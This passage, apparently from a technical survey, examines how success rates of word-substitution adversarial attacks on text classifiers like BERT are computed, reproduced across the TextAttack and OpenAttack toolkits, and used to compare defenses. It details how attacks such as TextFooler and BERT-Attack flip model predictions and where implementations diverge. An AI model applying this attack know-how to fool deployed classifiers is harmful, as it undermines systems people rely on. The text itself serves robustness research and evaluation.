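The second count includes the model's own 80 mistakes as successes, so an attack that changed nothing would score 8%. The last count excludes only failures. Alzantot and colleagues avoid this by counting a text as a failure if the attack reaches its limit on rounds or changed words.

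Most papers use the first count, but *TextDecepter* (2020) defines the success rate as clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, which gives the 69% in the third row. *GenFighter* (2024) divides successes by "total attempted texts", which may or may not include texts the model already got wrong before the attack. Jin and colleagues and *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) divide wrong predictions by the total number of adversarial examples, which could describe the first count or the second.

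Published accuracies can show how a paper counted successes. On SNLI, TextFooler cut InferSent's accuracy from 84.3% to 3.5%. Dividing the drop by the original accuracy gives a success rate of 95.8%, while counting every text misclassified after the attack as a success gives 96.5%. Jin and colleagues report 95.8%, so they used the first method.

TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* describes a run on 200 texts. The model misclassified 43 of them, so the toolkit attacked the other 157 and changed the model's prediction on 128. The success rate was 81.5%, and the accuracy under attack was 14.5%.

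Some researchers attack only texts that the model classifies correctly. The accuracy under attack on such a sample is 100% minus the success rate, which isn't comparable with a figure from randomly chosen texts. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) introduced the particle swarm attack in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* and reported that it fooled BERT on 98.7% of correctly classified IMDB reviews. BERT's clean accuracy was 90.8%, so its accuracy under attack on randomly chosen reviews would be 0.908 × 0.013, or about 1.2%.

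All of these counts include flipped texts regardless of whether they are valid. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses human ratings to estimate a "real" success rate, and *DecisionRobust* (2026) reports a second rate that covers only altered inputs whose correct label is unchanged.

### How precise a success rate is

A success rate measured on $n$ attacked texts has a 95% margin of error of about

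$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

A success rate of 75% has a margin of error of ±2.8 points with 920 attacked texts and ±8.5 points with 100. If two attacks each run on their own sample of 100 texts, the difference between their success rates has a margin of error of about ±12 points.

Some published comparisons use samples this small. Morris and colleagues tested TextAttack's recipes on 1,000 texts from most datasets but on only 100 from IMDB, because some attacks would have needed more than four days for 1,000 reviews. Li and colleagues compare BERT-Attack with the genetic attack, which they ran on only 50 IMDB reviews and 50 fake-news articles. With 50 texts, the margin of error is about 14 points.

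The genetic attack's results in that comparison may also use a different denominator. Li and colleagues list accuracies under attack of 45.7% on IMDB and 58.3% on fake news, but a share of 50 texts is always an even whole percentage. The figures fit 21 of 46 texts and 28 of 48, so they may exclude texts that the model misclassified before the attack. The BERT-Attack and TextFooler figures in the same column include such texts.

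*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020) tested its own attack on whole test sets but PWWS on 1,000 texts from each, because the original PWWS code was too slow. The PWWS results have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The new attack's lead against a recurrent network on IMDB (99.1% to 84.1%) is far larger than that, but its lead against a convolutional network on AG News (86.5% to 86.0%) could easily be chance.

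Running both attacks on the same texts makes a comparison more precise. If $b$ texts fall only to the first attack and $c$ only to the second, the difference in success rates is $(b-c)/n$, with a margin of

$$\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Lee and colleagues compared two attacks, BBA and PWWS, on the same 500 AG News stories. Only BBA succeeded on 101 of the stories, and only PWWS succeeded on 5. BBA's success rate was therefore 19.2 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. The margin would have been 5.9 points if each attack had been tested on a separate sample of 500 stories.

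These margins cover only the choice of texts. Results can also change when a researcher retrains the victim model or repeats an attack that makes random choices. Some models also give different answers to the same text. *DecisionRobust* therefore repeats identical requests and measures how often the decision becomes wrong without an attack. In every group of texts, this happened less often than the attacks succeeded, but an attack's success rate on such a model means little without that baseline.

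### Six samples of the same film reviews

IMDB has 25,000 test reviews, and papers that report results "on IMDB" attack quite different parts of it.

| Paper | Reviews attacked | Length | Victim models and clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | 1,000, all classified correctly | At most 100 words | LSTM, 90% |
| Zang and colleagues | 1,000, all classified correctly | 10 to 100 words | LSTM, 89.1%; BERT, 90.8% |
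| Jin and colleagues | 1,000 at random | 215 words on average | LSTM, 89.8%; BERT, 90.9% |
| Li and colleagues | 1,000 at random, 50 for the genetic attack | 215 words on average | BERT, 90.9% |
| Meng and Wattenhofer | All, or 1,000 for PWWS | Cut at 600 words, 258 on average | Convolutional, 88.5%; recurrent, 85.7% |
| Morris and colleagues | 100 at random | – | LSTM and BERT |

Li and colleagues say they use the same test texts as both the genetic attack paper and the TextFooler paper, and so do Maheshwary and colleagues. But those two earlier papers can't have used the same IMDB reviews, because the genetic attack paper limited reviews to 100 words and the TextFooler paper's averaged 215. Li and colleagues presumably used the TextFooler paper's texts and models, since their clean accuracies on IMDB, AG News and fake news match that paper's to the decimal.

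The genetic attack's reported success rate against LSTMs on IMDB therefore varies between papers. Alzantot and colleagues report 97.0%, and *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2020) reports 98.7% against a model with a clean accuracy of only 83.1%. Zang and colleagues report 86.9%, even though they copied the 100-word limit and allowed slightly more words to be changed. They also barred replacement words outside the model's vocabulary, which may explain part of the lower rate.

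Zang and colleagues discard altered texts in which more than 25% of the words changed. When an attack flips the labels of 800 of 1,000 texts and 50 of those 800 exceed this limit, the success rate is 75% if the 50 count as failures and 79% if they are excluded from the sample. Researchers who discard texts need to report which method they used.

The sample can also differ from the test set it supposedly comes from. Jin and colleagues report that three models each classified 99.9% of about 2,000 fake-news test articles correctly, so each model made two or three errors. On their random sample of 1,000, they report 97.8% for BERT and 94.0% for the LSTM, which means 22 and 60 errors. A sample can't contain more errors than the full set, so the models, articles or preprocessing must have differed between the two measurements.

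*GenFighter* measures clean accuracy on the full test set and accuracy under attack on 1,000 texts. Using both figures in the conversion formula usually causes only a small error. For TextFooler on IMDB, it would change BERT's 85.0% to 85.2%.

### The victim model

Two models with the same name can differ a lot. BERT's clean accuracy on MR is 86.0% in the TextFooler paper and 97.2% in *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (2022), which links to TextAttack's collection of trained models. The difference may come from MR's test set. For the TextFooler paper, Jin and colleagues made their own by setting aside 10% of the reviews, so if someone else trained a model on a different split, its training data could include some of the test reviews. The 97.2% accuracy is 11 points above the usual level, which is a reason to check for this overlap.

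Differences in clean accuracy can make the measures disagree about which model is more robust. Suppose an attack succeeds on 75% of the correctly classified texts for both versions of BERT. The second version looks more robust by accuracy under attack, which is 24.3%, compared with 21.5% for the first, but less robust by *TextDecepter*'s definition, which gives the attack a score of 72.9%, compared with 64.5% for the first.

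Jin and colleagues observe that more accurate models are generally harder to attack, but accuracy alone doesn't explain how well a model resists attack. On IMDB, the LSTM and BERT differ in accuracy by about one point before the attack, yet TextFooler reduces the LSTM's accuracy to 0.3% and BERT's to 13.6%.

Success rates also depend on how the target model was trained. The BAE paper used LSTMs with counter-fitted word vectors, while TextAttack's LSTMs use ordinary ones. BAE's success rate on IMDB was 73.2% against the BAE paper's LSTMs and 88.8% against TextAttack's. Morris and colleagues expected a higher rate because TextAttack's models are less robust to swaps between neighbouring counter-fitted vectors. But BAE takes its replacements from BERT, so this can explain only part of the difference.

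### Text length and number of classes

Meng and Wattenhofer's attack succeeded less often on AG News than on IMDB and changed a larger share of the words. They suggest this is because AG News has four classes instead of two and its texts are shorter. Alzantot and colleagues also attribute their lower success rate on SNLI to short texts, since their cap on changed words allows only two changes in a nine-word sentence.

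The results for TextFooler against BERT don't follow this pattern. The success rates below come from the accuracies that Jin and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Average words | Classes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 8 | 3 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% |
| MR | 20 | 2 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% |
| AG News | 43 | 4 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% |
| Yelp | 152 | 2 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% |
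| IMDB | 215 | 2 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% |
| Fake news | 885 | 2 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80.3% |

The shortest texts were the easiest to attack and the longest the hardest. TextFooler has no cap on changed words, and its sentence check may have barely applied to SNLI's short texts. The datasets also differ in subject and task, so this table can't show the effect of length or the number of classes. Comparing short and long texts within one dataset would be a better test of the effect of length.

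The mix of classes in the sample can also affect the measured success rate. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the model call a real news article fake, but much harder to do the reverse. If an attack succeeded on 95% of real articles and 65% of fake ones, its overall success rate would be 80% on an even mix and 89% on a sample with four real articles for every fake one.

When a text is truncated, an attack can't flip the prediction by changing words past the cutoff. Truncation also affects the measured percentage of words changed. If a model receives only the first 100 words of a 300-word review and an attack changes six of them, the attack has changed 2% of the review but 6% of the model's input.

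### Measures of how much the text changed

Papers usually report the share of words changed alongside the success rate. They can average the share for each text or divide the total number of words changed by the total number of words. If an attack changes 2 words in a 10-word text and 10 in a 200-word text, the first method gives 12.5% and the second 5.7%. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) instead reports the average number of words replaced. Ten replacements are 5% of an average IMDB review and 23% of an average AG News story.

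*TCAB* (2022) collected 1.5 million successful attacks by twelve methods. It found only a weak correlation between the share of words changed and attack success.

Similarity scores depend on the encoder. Jin and colleagues and Li and colleagues use the Universal Sentence Encoder, while Wang and colleagues use the language model T5, so a score of 0.85 from one encoder isn't equivalent to 0.85 from the other. An attack that uses an encoder as a constraint also has an advantage when the same encoder scores its results. Similarity may add little information beyond the share of words changed, which accounted for 94% of the variation in average similarity for classification and 97% for sentence pairs across the datasets and models that Jin and colleagues tested.

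Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For $n$ words $w_1,\dots,w_n$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each word after reading the ones before it. Lower values mean more predictable text. Zang and colleagues report the perplexity of the altered texts, which for their attack on BERT was about 91 on IMDB and 290 on SST-2, a set of short film reviews. This difference need not come from the attack, since the original texts probably differ in perplexity too. Yoo and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the percentage change from the original text.

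Papers also count grammar errors differently. Zang and colleagues report the percentage increase in errors, while Morris and colleagues, in their study of constraints, report the percentage of texts with added errors. If 100 texts contain 1,000 errors and an attack adds one error to each of 50 texts, the first measure is 5% and the second is 50%.

### Averages that leave out the failures

Most of these measures are averages over successful attacks. *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* (2017) explains that the similarity between a text and its adversarial version is meaningful only if the attack produced such a version. But as with query counts, two such averages can be taken over different sets of texts.

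Averaging the percentage of words changed over only the successful attacks can make a more robust model look less robust. Suppose an attack fools a model on 80 texts, changing 5% of the words in 40 easy ones and 25% in 40 hard ones, an average of 15%. The researcher then retrains the model to resist the attack. The attack now has to change 8% of the words in the 40 easy texts, and it succeeds on only 5 of the hard ones, still changing 25% of their words. The average drops to 9.9%, even though no text has become easier to attack.

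Meng and Wattenhofer seem to have observed this effect. When they trained models on adversarial texts, the share of words their attack had to change first rose and then fell, while its success rate kept dropping. They suggest that the models first learned to resist the heavily altered texts, which left mostly lightly altered ones among the successes. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) treats a higher share of changed words as a sign of a more robust model. By that rule, Meng and Wattenhofer's models would have become less robust later in training.

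Yoo and colleagues avoided this bias by comparing only texts that every search method attacked successfully. The table lists similarity and perplexity along with the share of words changed for attacks on BERT on Yelp, using replacement words from counter-fitted vectors.

| Search method | Words changed | Similarity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, 8 texts | 3.2% | 0.950 | 20.1% |
| Genetic | 5.1% | 0.936 | 33.9% |
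| Particle swarm | 6.6% | 0.929 | 47.3% |
| Ranked, deletion | 6.9% | 0.928 | 47.2% |
| Random order | 8.2% | 0.920 | 59.1% |

Particle swarm search had a higher success rate than ranking by deletion, but it altered these texts about as much. Adding another weak method to the comparison would shrink the set of shared texts further.

As with the query budget, a curve can include the failures. For each limit on the share of words changed, it shows the share of all attacked texts that the attack flips within that limit.

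If the researcher in the retraining example attacked 100 texts each time, the share flipped by changing at most 5% of the words falls from 40% to zero after retraining, and the share flipped by changing at most 25% falls from 80% to 45%. The curve after retraining is never above the earlier one, although the average made the model look easier to fool.

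## Rerunning a published attack

Researchers who test a new attack or defense need older attacks for comparison, and many run a toolkit's version of them. The toolkit version's success rate can differ greatly from the published rate, and the cause may be any of the settings described so far or the software itself.

### Same code or new code

*Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) borrows a distinction from Belz and colleagues' work on reproducibility in language research. Researchers can repeat an experiment under the same conditions, with the original code and data where possible, or deliberately change some settings to see whether the results stay comparable. Running TextFooler's code on the BERT model released with it is a repeat, while running TextAttack's recipe for the same attack on another BERT model changes the settings. If a repeat gives a different number,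 the published account is probably incomplete or wrong somewhere. When the settings were changed, a different number may only mean that the result depends on them.

Belz and colleagues examined 34 studies that tried to reproduce results under the same conditions. Only 14.03% of the reproduced values matched the originals exactly, 59.2% were worse, and a quarter of the deviations were larger than 5%.

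*Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* also distinguishes between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. In the BAE paper, the replacement version of BAE succeeded on 48.3% of MR reviews against BERT, and TextFooler succeeded on 64.0%. The rates in TextAttack are 61.5% and 88.7%. The values differ, but both sets of results support the finding that TextFooler succeeds more often and the conclusion that BERT is easy to fool. A researcher who wants to show that a new attack beats BAE by five percentage points also needs to reproduce the value.

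### From the paper's number to the toolkit's

The first step is to run the original code, unchanged, with the same victim model weights and the exact test texts. If this doesn't reproduce the paper's number, comparing the paper with a toolkit won't explain the gap.

The results of a rerun depend on the target model's weights as much as on the attack code. In July 2020, a user asked on TextFooler's *Issues* page whether the shared models had already been trained on adversarial texts, and the question was still open in May 2024. If the models had been trained that way, an ordinary BERT model would probably be easier to fool than the one in the paper.

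The researcher next runs the toolkit's recipe on the same weights and texts, so that only the attack's implementation differs. The researcher then changes the recipe's settings to match the original's, one at a time, and reruns the attack after each change until the gap between their results closes. The settings interact, so the share of the gap that each one explains depends on the order of the changes. Testing each change in the toolkit and, in reverse, in the original code shows how much the order matters.

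It often helps to trace one text on which the two versions disagree. Suppose both versions rank "perfect" first in "Perfect performance by the actor". If only one proposes "spotless" as a replacement, the replacement lists must differ. If both propose it but only one rejects it, a constraint differs. This finds the first cause of a mismatch, but there may be others after it.

### Toolkit results beside the originals

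Morris and colleagues ran five of TextAttack's attack recipes on the library's own models and samples, then compared the success rates with the published figures. Each cell below gives the published rate and then TextAttack's, in percent.

| Victim model and dataset | TextFooler | Particle swarm | BAE | Genetic attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, MR | 96.2 / 97.4 | – | 70.2 / 74.4 | – | – |
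| LSTM, SST-2 | – | 93.8 / 96.5 | – | – | – |
| LSTM, IMDB | 99.7 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 73.2 / 88.8 | 97.0 / 73.0 | – |
| LSTM, AG News | 95.8 / 95.3 | – | – | – | 72.5 / 83.4 |
| BERT, MR | 86.7 / 88.7 | – | 48.3 / 61.5 | – | – |
| BERT, SST-2 | – | 91.2 / 91.3 | – | – | – |
| BERT, IMDB | 85.0 / 100.0 | 98.7 / 100.0 | 45.9 / 55.6 | – | – |
| BERT, SNLI | 95.5 / 96.3 | 78.9 / 91.8 | – | – | – |
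| BERT, AG News | 86.7 / 79.5 | – | – | – | – |

One of the 18 pairs matches exactly, and half differ by more than 5% of the published value. TextAttack's rate is higher in 14 pairs and lower in three. Belz and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which most reruns did worse.

The largest gap, 24 points for the genetic attack, isn't really a failed reproduction, because Morris and colleagues ran a later, faster version of the attack. This version uses a different language model and compares each candidate with the original word instead of the previous replacement. They expected these stricter rules to lower the success rate.

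TextAttack's recipe for particle swarm search merges the three synonym lists that the original paper built for its separate datasets. This gives the attack more words to choose from, which may explain some of the 13 extra points on SNLI.

Nothing in their notes explains why TextFooler went from 85.0% to 100.0% against BERT on IMDB. They attacked only 100 reviews, but a sample of that size would almost never give 100% if the true rate were 85%. The BERT models differ, and the preprocessing may differ too.

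On IMDB, the share of words changed fell from 14.7% in the original paper to 4.0% in TextAttack for the genetic attack, and from 3.7% to 1.3% for particle swarm search against the LSTM. Both papers had limited their reviews to 100 words, which may explain their higher shares, since an attack needs to change a smaller share of a long review. On SNLI, TextFooler's success rate hardly changed, but the share of words changed fell from 18.5% to 7.2%. The attack edits only one sentence of each pair. If TextAttack divides by the words in both sentences and the paper divided by the words in one, that difference accounts for much of the fall.

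### Putting a number on the variation

*Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* uses a coefficient of variation adjusted for small samples, written CV\*. For $n$ results with average $\bar{x}$ and sample standard deviation $s$, it is

$$\mathrm{CV}^*=100\left(1+\frac{1}{4n}\right)\frac{s}{c_n\,\bar{x}}$$

The standard deviation of a small sample tends to be too low, and the factor $c_n$ corrects for this. The value of $c_n$ is 0.798 for two results, 0.886 for three and 0.921 for four.

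TextFooler's attack on BERT with MR reviews has at least four published success rates. The original paper's accuracies give 86.6%, TextAttack's table gives 88.7%, and a rerun in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, the study of constraints by Morris and colleagues, gives 91.1%. The BAE paper's accuracies give 64.0%. The average is 82.6% and the standard deviation 12.5 points, so

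$$\mathrm{CV}^*=100\times1.0625\times\frac{12.5}{0.921\times82.6}\approx17.5\%$$

Three of the four results agree fairly well, with a CV\* of only 3.1%. The BAE paper's rerun differs from them, probably because it used a stricter similarity threshold.

Whether 17.5% is bad depends on what is normal for the field. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) gives typical values of less than 10% for enzyme tests and 20% to 50% for tests on cells and live animals. Language research has no such established ranges, though the paper predicts that automatic measurements will vary much less than human ratings. It recommends first measuring how much results vary when nothing is deliberately changed.

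A later rerun gives a rough idea of that baseline. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports success rates against BERT on SST-2 of 66.4% for BAE and 95.2% for TextFooler, compared with 66.6% and 94.8% in TextAttack's 2020 table. With only two results, CV\* is almost exactly the gap divided by the average, which is below 0.5% for both attacks. On the same measure, the original BAE paper and TextAttack differ by 24% for BAE on MR. Variation between runs is therefore very unlikely to explain the larger gaps in the table.

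CV\* has a weakness when success rates are high. If a researcher reports the share of texts on which TextFooler failed instead of the share on which it succeeded, the four results become 13.4%, 11.3%, 8.9% and 36.0%. The differences in percentage points are the same, but the average is much smaller, so CV\* rises from 17.5% to 83%. A CV\* for success rates therefore can't be compared with one for accuracy under attack.

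To compare a whole set of results, researchers usually calculate a correlation instead, as *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) explains in its reproduction of a study of translation errors. The correlation between TextFooler's seven published rates and TextAttack's is 0.52. It rises to 0.92 when the result for BERT on IMDB is excluded, so that result deserves the most investigation.

### What the toolkits package

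The main alternative to TextAttack is OpenAttack, a Python toolkit by Zeng and colleagues. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), whose team used attacks from these toolkits, says TextAttack offers 16 attacks and 82 trained models. It says OpenAttack has more types of attack, including ones that rewrite whole sentences, and supports Chinese and parallel processing. TextAttack now lists 21 attacks, has recipes for Chinese, French and Spanish, and can spread a run over several graphics processors.

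*Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) calls TextAttack's architecture relatively rigorous and OpenAttack more flexible. TextAttack's separate components make it easier to change one setting at a time. For example, a user can replace a recipe's sentence constraint without changing the rest. In OpenAttack's version of BERT-Attack, the ranking, replacements and limits are all in one class, and the cap on changed words is hard-coded.

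Agreement between the toolkits isn't always independent confirmation. OpenAttack's version of BAE adapts BERT-Attack's code and links to TextAttack's recipe as its reference implementation.

### The many versions of BERT-Attack

BERT-Attack shows how far apart implementations under one name can be.

| Setting | Li and colleagues | TextAttack | OpenAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacements per word | 48 | 48 until July 2026, then 8 | 36 |
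| Cap on words changed | 40% for most datasets | 40% | About 20% |
| Sentence similarity | Varies by dataset, checked afterwards | 0.2, checked during the attack | Not checked |
| Capital letters | – | Kept | Removed |

In July 2026, TextAttack's source code for BERT-Attack still had 48 replacements per word. By late August, the documentation gave a default of 8, chosen to keep the running time manageable. The change probably came with version 0.3.11, released on 14 August. Anyone who runs the recipe by name now gets a smaller search space. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tests its defense with TextAttack's "default implementation" of BERT-Attack. A defense tested the same way now would probably face a weaker attack, and might look better for that reason alone.

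The long running times come from rarer words, which BERT splits into two or more pieces because its vocabulary is limited. BERT-Attack predicts replacements for each piece and then considers every combination. With 48 predictions per piece, a word in two pieces has 2,304 combinations, a word in three has 110,592, and a word in four has over 5 million. With 8 predictions, the numbers fall to 64, 512 and 4,096. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, BERT-Attack took about 190 times as long per text as BAE in one test, and the standard deviation was seven times the average, so a few texts evidently took most of the time.

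The method is supposed to rank these combinations by perplexity and keep the best. As of April 2024, the code in TextAttack's *Word Swap by BERT-Masked LM* calculates the perplexity of every combination and sorts the list, but never stores the sorted version. It then keeps the first 48 usable combinations in the order it generated them, with the last fragment changing fastest.

If BERT splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", the first 48 combinations all use its top predictions for "un" and "watch" and differ only in the ending. Those top predictions are probably "un" and "watch" themselves, because BERT's input includes the original word. The attack would then mostly try "unwatch" with various endings, and many of these combinations aren't words. Almost all of the 110,592 calculations would have no effect on the result.

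OpenAttack avoids a combinatorial explosion by taking only four predictions per fragment and keeping at most 24 combinations. It does sort these 24, but only after discarding the rest, so a word split into three fragments loses 40 of its 64 combinations before any are compared.

OpenAttack's code has other quirks that would be hard to guess from a success rate:

- The ranking loop stops one word early, so the attack never changes the last word of a text. This is harmless if the last item is a full stop, but in "Perfect performance by the actor" it protects "actor".
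- The attack stops only once the number of changes exceeds 20% of the words, so a 20-word text can have five changes instead of four.
- If no replacement for a word lowers the correct label's score, the text keeps the last one that the attack tried. The attack doesn't count this as a change, so a text can exceed the cap.
- The filter that removes antonyms is off unless the user turns it on.

The cap and the missing sentence check push the success rate in opposite directions, so OpenAttack's BERT-Attack isn't simply stricter or looser than TextAttack's.

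### Rules missing from PWWS and BAE

TextAttack's recipe for PWWS leaves out the original attack's replacement of names, because choosing new names requires the whole dataset and its correct labels in advance. The omission should matter most on news stories, which mention many people, places and companies. The recipe's only two constraints stop the attack from changing a word twice or changing stop words, so it doesn't check similarity or grammar. It therefore filters far less than TextFooler's recipe, and Morris and colleagues advise against comparing recipes directly because of such differences.

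TextAttack's version of BAE handles word fragments differently from the original. Garg and Ramakrishnan told TextAttack's developers by email that they discard fragments, and a comment in TextAttack's recipe quotes this. But as of April 2024, TextAttack's shared replacement code removed the marker from a fragment and kept the rest. If BERT predicts the ending "ing", the attack can propose "ing" as a word. The part-of-speech and similarity checks may reject it, but the candidate lists still differ from those Garg and Ramakrishnan describe.

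### Mismatches caused by software

Some differences between a rerun and the published attack come from how the code handles text, not from the attack's design. Older attack code often splits a text into tokens and discards the original, which causes errors in capitalization and word boundaries. Morris and colleagues give the example of "aren't" becoming "aren'too". TextAttack keeps the original text to prevent these errors, so its altered texts can differ from those produced by the code it reimplements.

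OpenAttack's implementation of BERT-Attack converts the text to lowercase before its first query. This makes no difference to a BERT model that ignores case, or on MR, where the reviews are already lowercase. On AG News or IMDB, a case-sensitive model may change its prediction before the attack has replaced any words, which affects the results.

Length limits can also change between versions. The BERT-Attack recipe that Morris and colleagues published in 2020 processed at most 256 tokens of a text, so it couldn't propose replacements for later words. By April 2024 the default was 512, which matters for the many IMDB reviews longer than 256 tokens.

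Part-of-speech constraints depend on an external tagger. TextAttack supports taggers from three language-processing libraries, NLTK, spaCy and flair, which sometimes label ambiguous words such as "biking" differently. Switching taggers therefore changes the search space even if the rule stays the same. Similarly, a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.84 is meaningful only for the encoder version that produced the scores, because a pair of texts that scored 0.84 may score 0.83 after the encoder is retrained.

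TextFooler does not replace words on its stop-word list, which TextAttack copies from the original code. The list includes "empty", "enough", "hundred", "didn't" and "haven't", but not "did" or "have". With another list, an attack might replace "empty" in a review that calls a film empty. The choice of list is probably a minor cause of differing results in most cases, since Zhan and colleagues found little difference between three standard lists.

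Caching may explain why Berger and colleagues reported about five times as many queries as Yoo and colleagues for genetic search on MR. TextAttack stores the victim model's output for each text and reuses it if the search returns to that text. According to Morris and colleagues, this alone made the genetic attack five times faster. The difference in query counts could arise if only one group counted repeated texts. But the two groups' counts for particle swarm search, which can also return to earlier texts, nearly agree, so this explanation remains a guess.

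In genetic and particle swarm attacks, random choices affect both the sample of texts and the search. Setting a separate seed for each lets a researcher repeat the search on the same texts and see how much the results vary because of the search alone.

Bugs can also change the sample. On GitHub, users reported an error in TextAttack's gradient-based word ranking that was linked to long texts, and in April 2024 one user couldn't find the setting that was supposed to fix it. A researcher who skips the texts that crash the attack ends up with a sample of shorter texts.

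### Old versions and missing files

TextAttack is in active use and had a release in August 2026, but its maintenance has been uneven. As of April 2025, its code had last changed in July 2024 and 72 issues were open, according to ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects. TextFooler's original code had last changed in December 2022, and ecosyste.ms listed 23 open issues.

An old repository is useful for repeating an attack because its code still does what it did for the paper. But the libraries it depends on keep changing, and an old script may no longer run. TextAttack's *Releases* page shows that version 0.3.10 renamed the BERT sentence constraint and changed how word swaps work. The renamed constraint causes an error that the user will notice, but the cut from 48 replacements to 8 changes the success rate without causing an error.

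Installing the version of TextAttack a paper used avoids both problems. For instance, the code for the tightened TextFooler comes with a note that its attacks were tested with version 0.2.10.

Rerunning an attack requires the files it used as well as the right software version. TextAttack downloads trained models and dataset samples when they are first needed and keeps them in a local folder. TextFooler's victim models were on a shared online drive. If a host deletes or replaces one of these files, the same command fails or attacks a different model. Researchers can guard against this by archiving their local copies with their results.

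## Comparing defenses under the same attack settings

A defense changes a classifier or its training so that attacks fail more often. Defense papers usually measure the benefit as accuracy under attack, so any setting that weakens the attack makes the defense look stronger.

Even an undefended model can look robust when the attack is restricted. TextFooler seldom fooled an ordinary BERT on MR when it had only 50 queries per review, or when Morris and colleagues tightened its constraints. Researchers therefore need to run the same attack on the undefended model to avoid crediting the defense with robustness that comes from a weak attack.

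The ranking of defenses can still depend on the attack. A defense that forces attacks to use more queries benefits from a small query budget, and a defense built around a list of synonyms benefits if the attack uses the same list.

### Four limits for eleven defenses

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tests eleven defenses, all applied to BERT, against the same attacks and sets four limits on every attack.

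| Limit | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 30% on AG News, 10% on IMDB | Attacks without a cap sometimes change every word, and IMDB reviews are much longer |
| Replacements per word | 50 | More than 50 hardly strengthened the attacks and would admit worse synonyms |
| Sentence similarity | At least 0.84 | The altered text should keep its meaning |
| Queries | 50 times the number of words | A greedy search replaces each word at most once |

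The limit averages 2,200 queries for an AG News story and 10,400 for an IMDB review. Greedy attacks usually need far fewer, but a genetic search can use up the AG News limit in its first round. Li, Xu and colleagues tested only greedy attacks because they found that genetic and particle swarm attacks were slow and did poorly under the limit. Their ranking of defenses may not hold against other search methods.

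Their paper also leaves some settings unclear. It describes the similarity score as a cosine but takes its 0.84 threshold from TextFooler and TextAttack, which apply it to angular similarity. The choice matters little at 0.84, because the cosine version allows an angle only about 4° wider. The paper also says the attacks took synonyms from ordinary GloVe word vectors when the team chose the limits, but from counter-fitted vectors in the main tests.

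The table shows accuracy under attack, in percent, for six of the twelve models. Data augmentation adds attacked texts to the training set. FreeLB slightly shifts the word vectors during training, in directions that increase the model's error. FreeLB++, the team's own version, uses larger shifts. SAFER and RanMASK classify many random variants of each text, made by swapping in synonyms (SAFER) or hiding words (RanMASK), and combine the results.

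| Defense | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 27.2 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Data augmentation | 38.6 | 42.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| SAFER | 31.8 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 37.9 | 49.5 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5 | 41.8 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++ did best in three of these four tests, but against BERT-Attack on AG News it came seventh of the eleven defenses. It led FreeLB by 20 points against TextFooler and trailed it by 2 against BERT-Attack. With 1,000 texts, a 2-point gap could be due to chance, but testing only with BERT-Attack on AG News would have shown no improvement over FreeLB.

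Against TextFooler, RanMASK beat SAFER on AG News but lost to it by 17.5 points on IMDB. This reversal may partly reflect the number of variants used, since both defenses combined 100 variants of each AG News story but only 16 of each IMDB review.

RanMASK and data augmentation had almost the same accuracy against TextFooler on AG News, but TextFooler used an average of 583 queries against RanMASK and 405 against data augmentation. With a limit of a few hundred queries, RanMASK would probably have looked clearly better.

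### Where the results differ from the original papers

Some defenses prepare the model for a fixed list of synonyms. Earlier papers on SAFER, DNE and ASCC gave these defenses the attacker's list. Li, Xu and colleagues object that nobody can know which synonyms a real attacker will use, so they gave the defenses a different list. The change lowered accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 46.6% to 31.8% for SAFER, from 44.9% to 28.7% for DNE and from 39.0% to 28.2% for ASCC. SAFER therefore beats RanMASK's 37.9% only when SAFER is given the attacker's list.

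About 70% of the words in the defenders' synonym list also appeared in the attackers' list, which included 73% of the defenders' synonyms for those words. An attacker whose list overlapped less with the defenders' might do more damage.

*SAFER* (2020) reports certified accuracy, which counts a text only if researchers can prove, with high probability, that no permitted substitution changes the label. The guarantee covers substitutions from a known list, so it doesn't extend to the words that BERT-Attack generates. Researchers can measure accuracy under attack for any attack, but it provides no such guarantee. More recent work on certificates includes *S-GBT* (2026).

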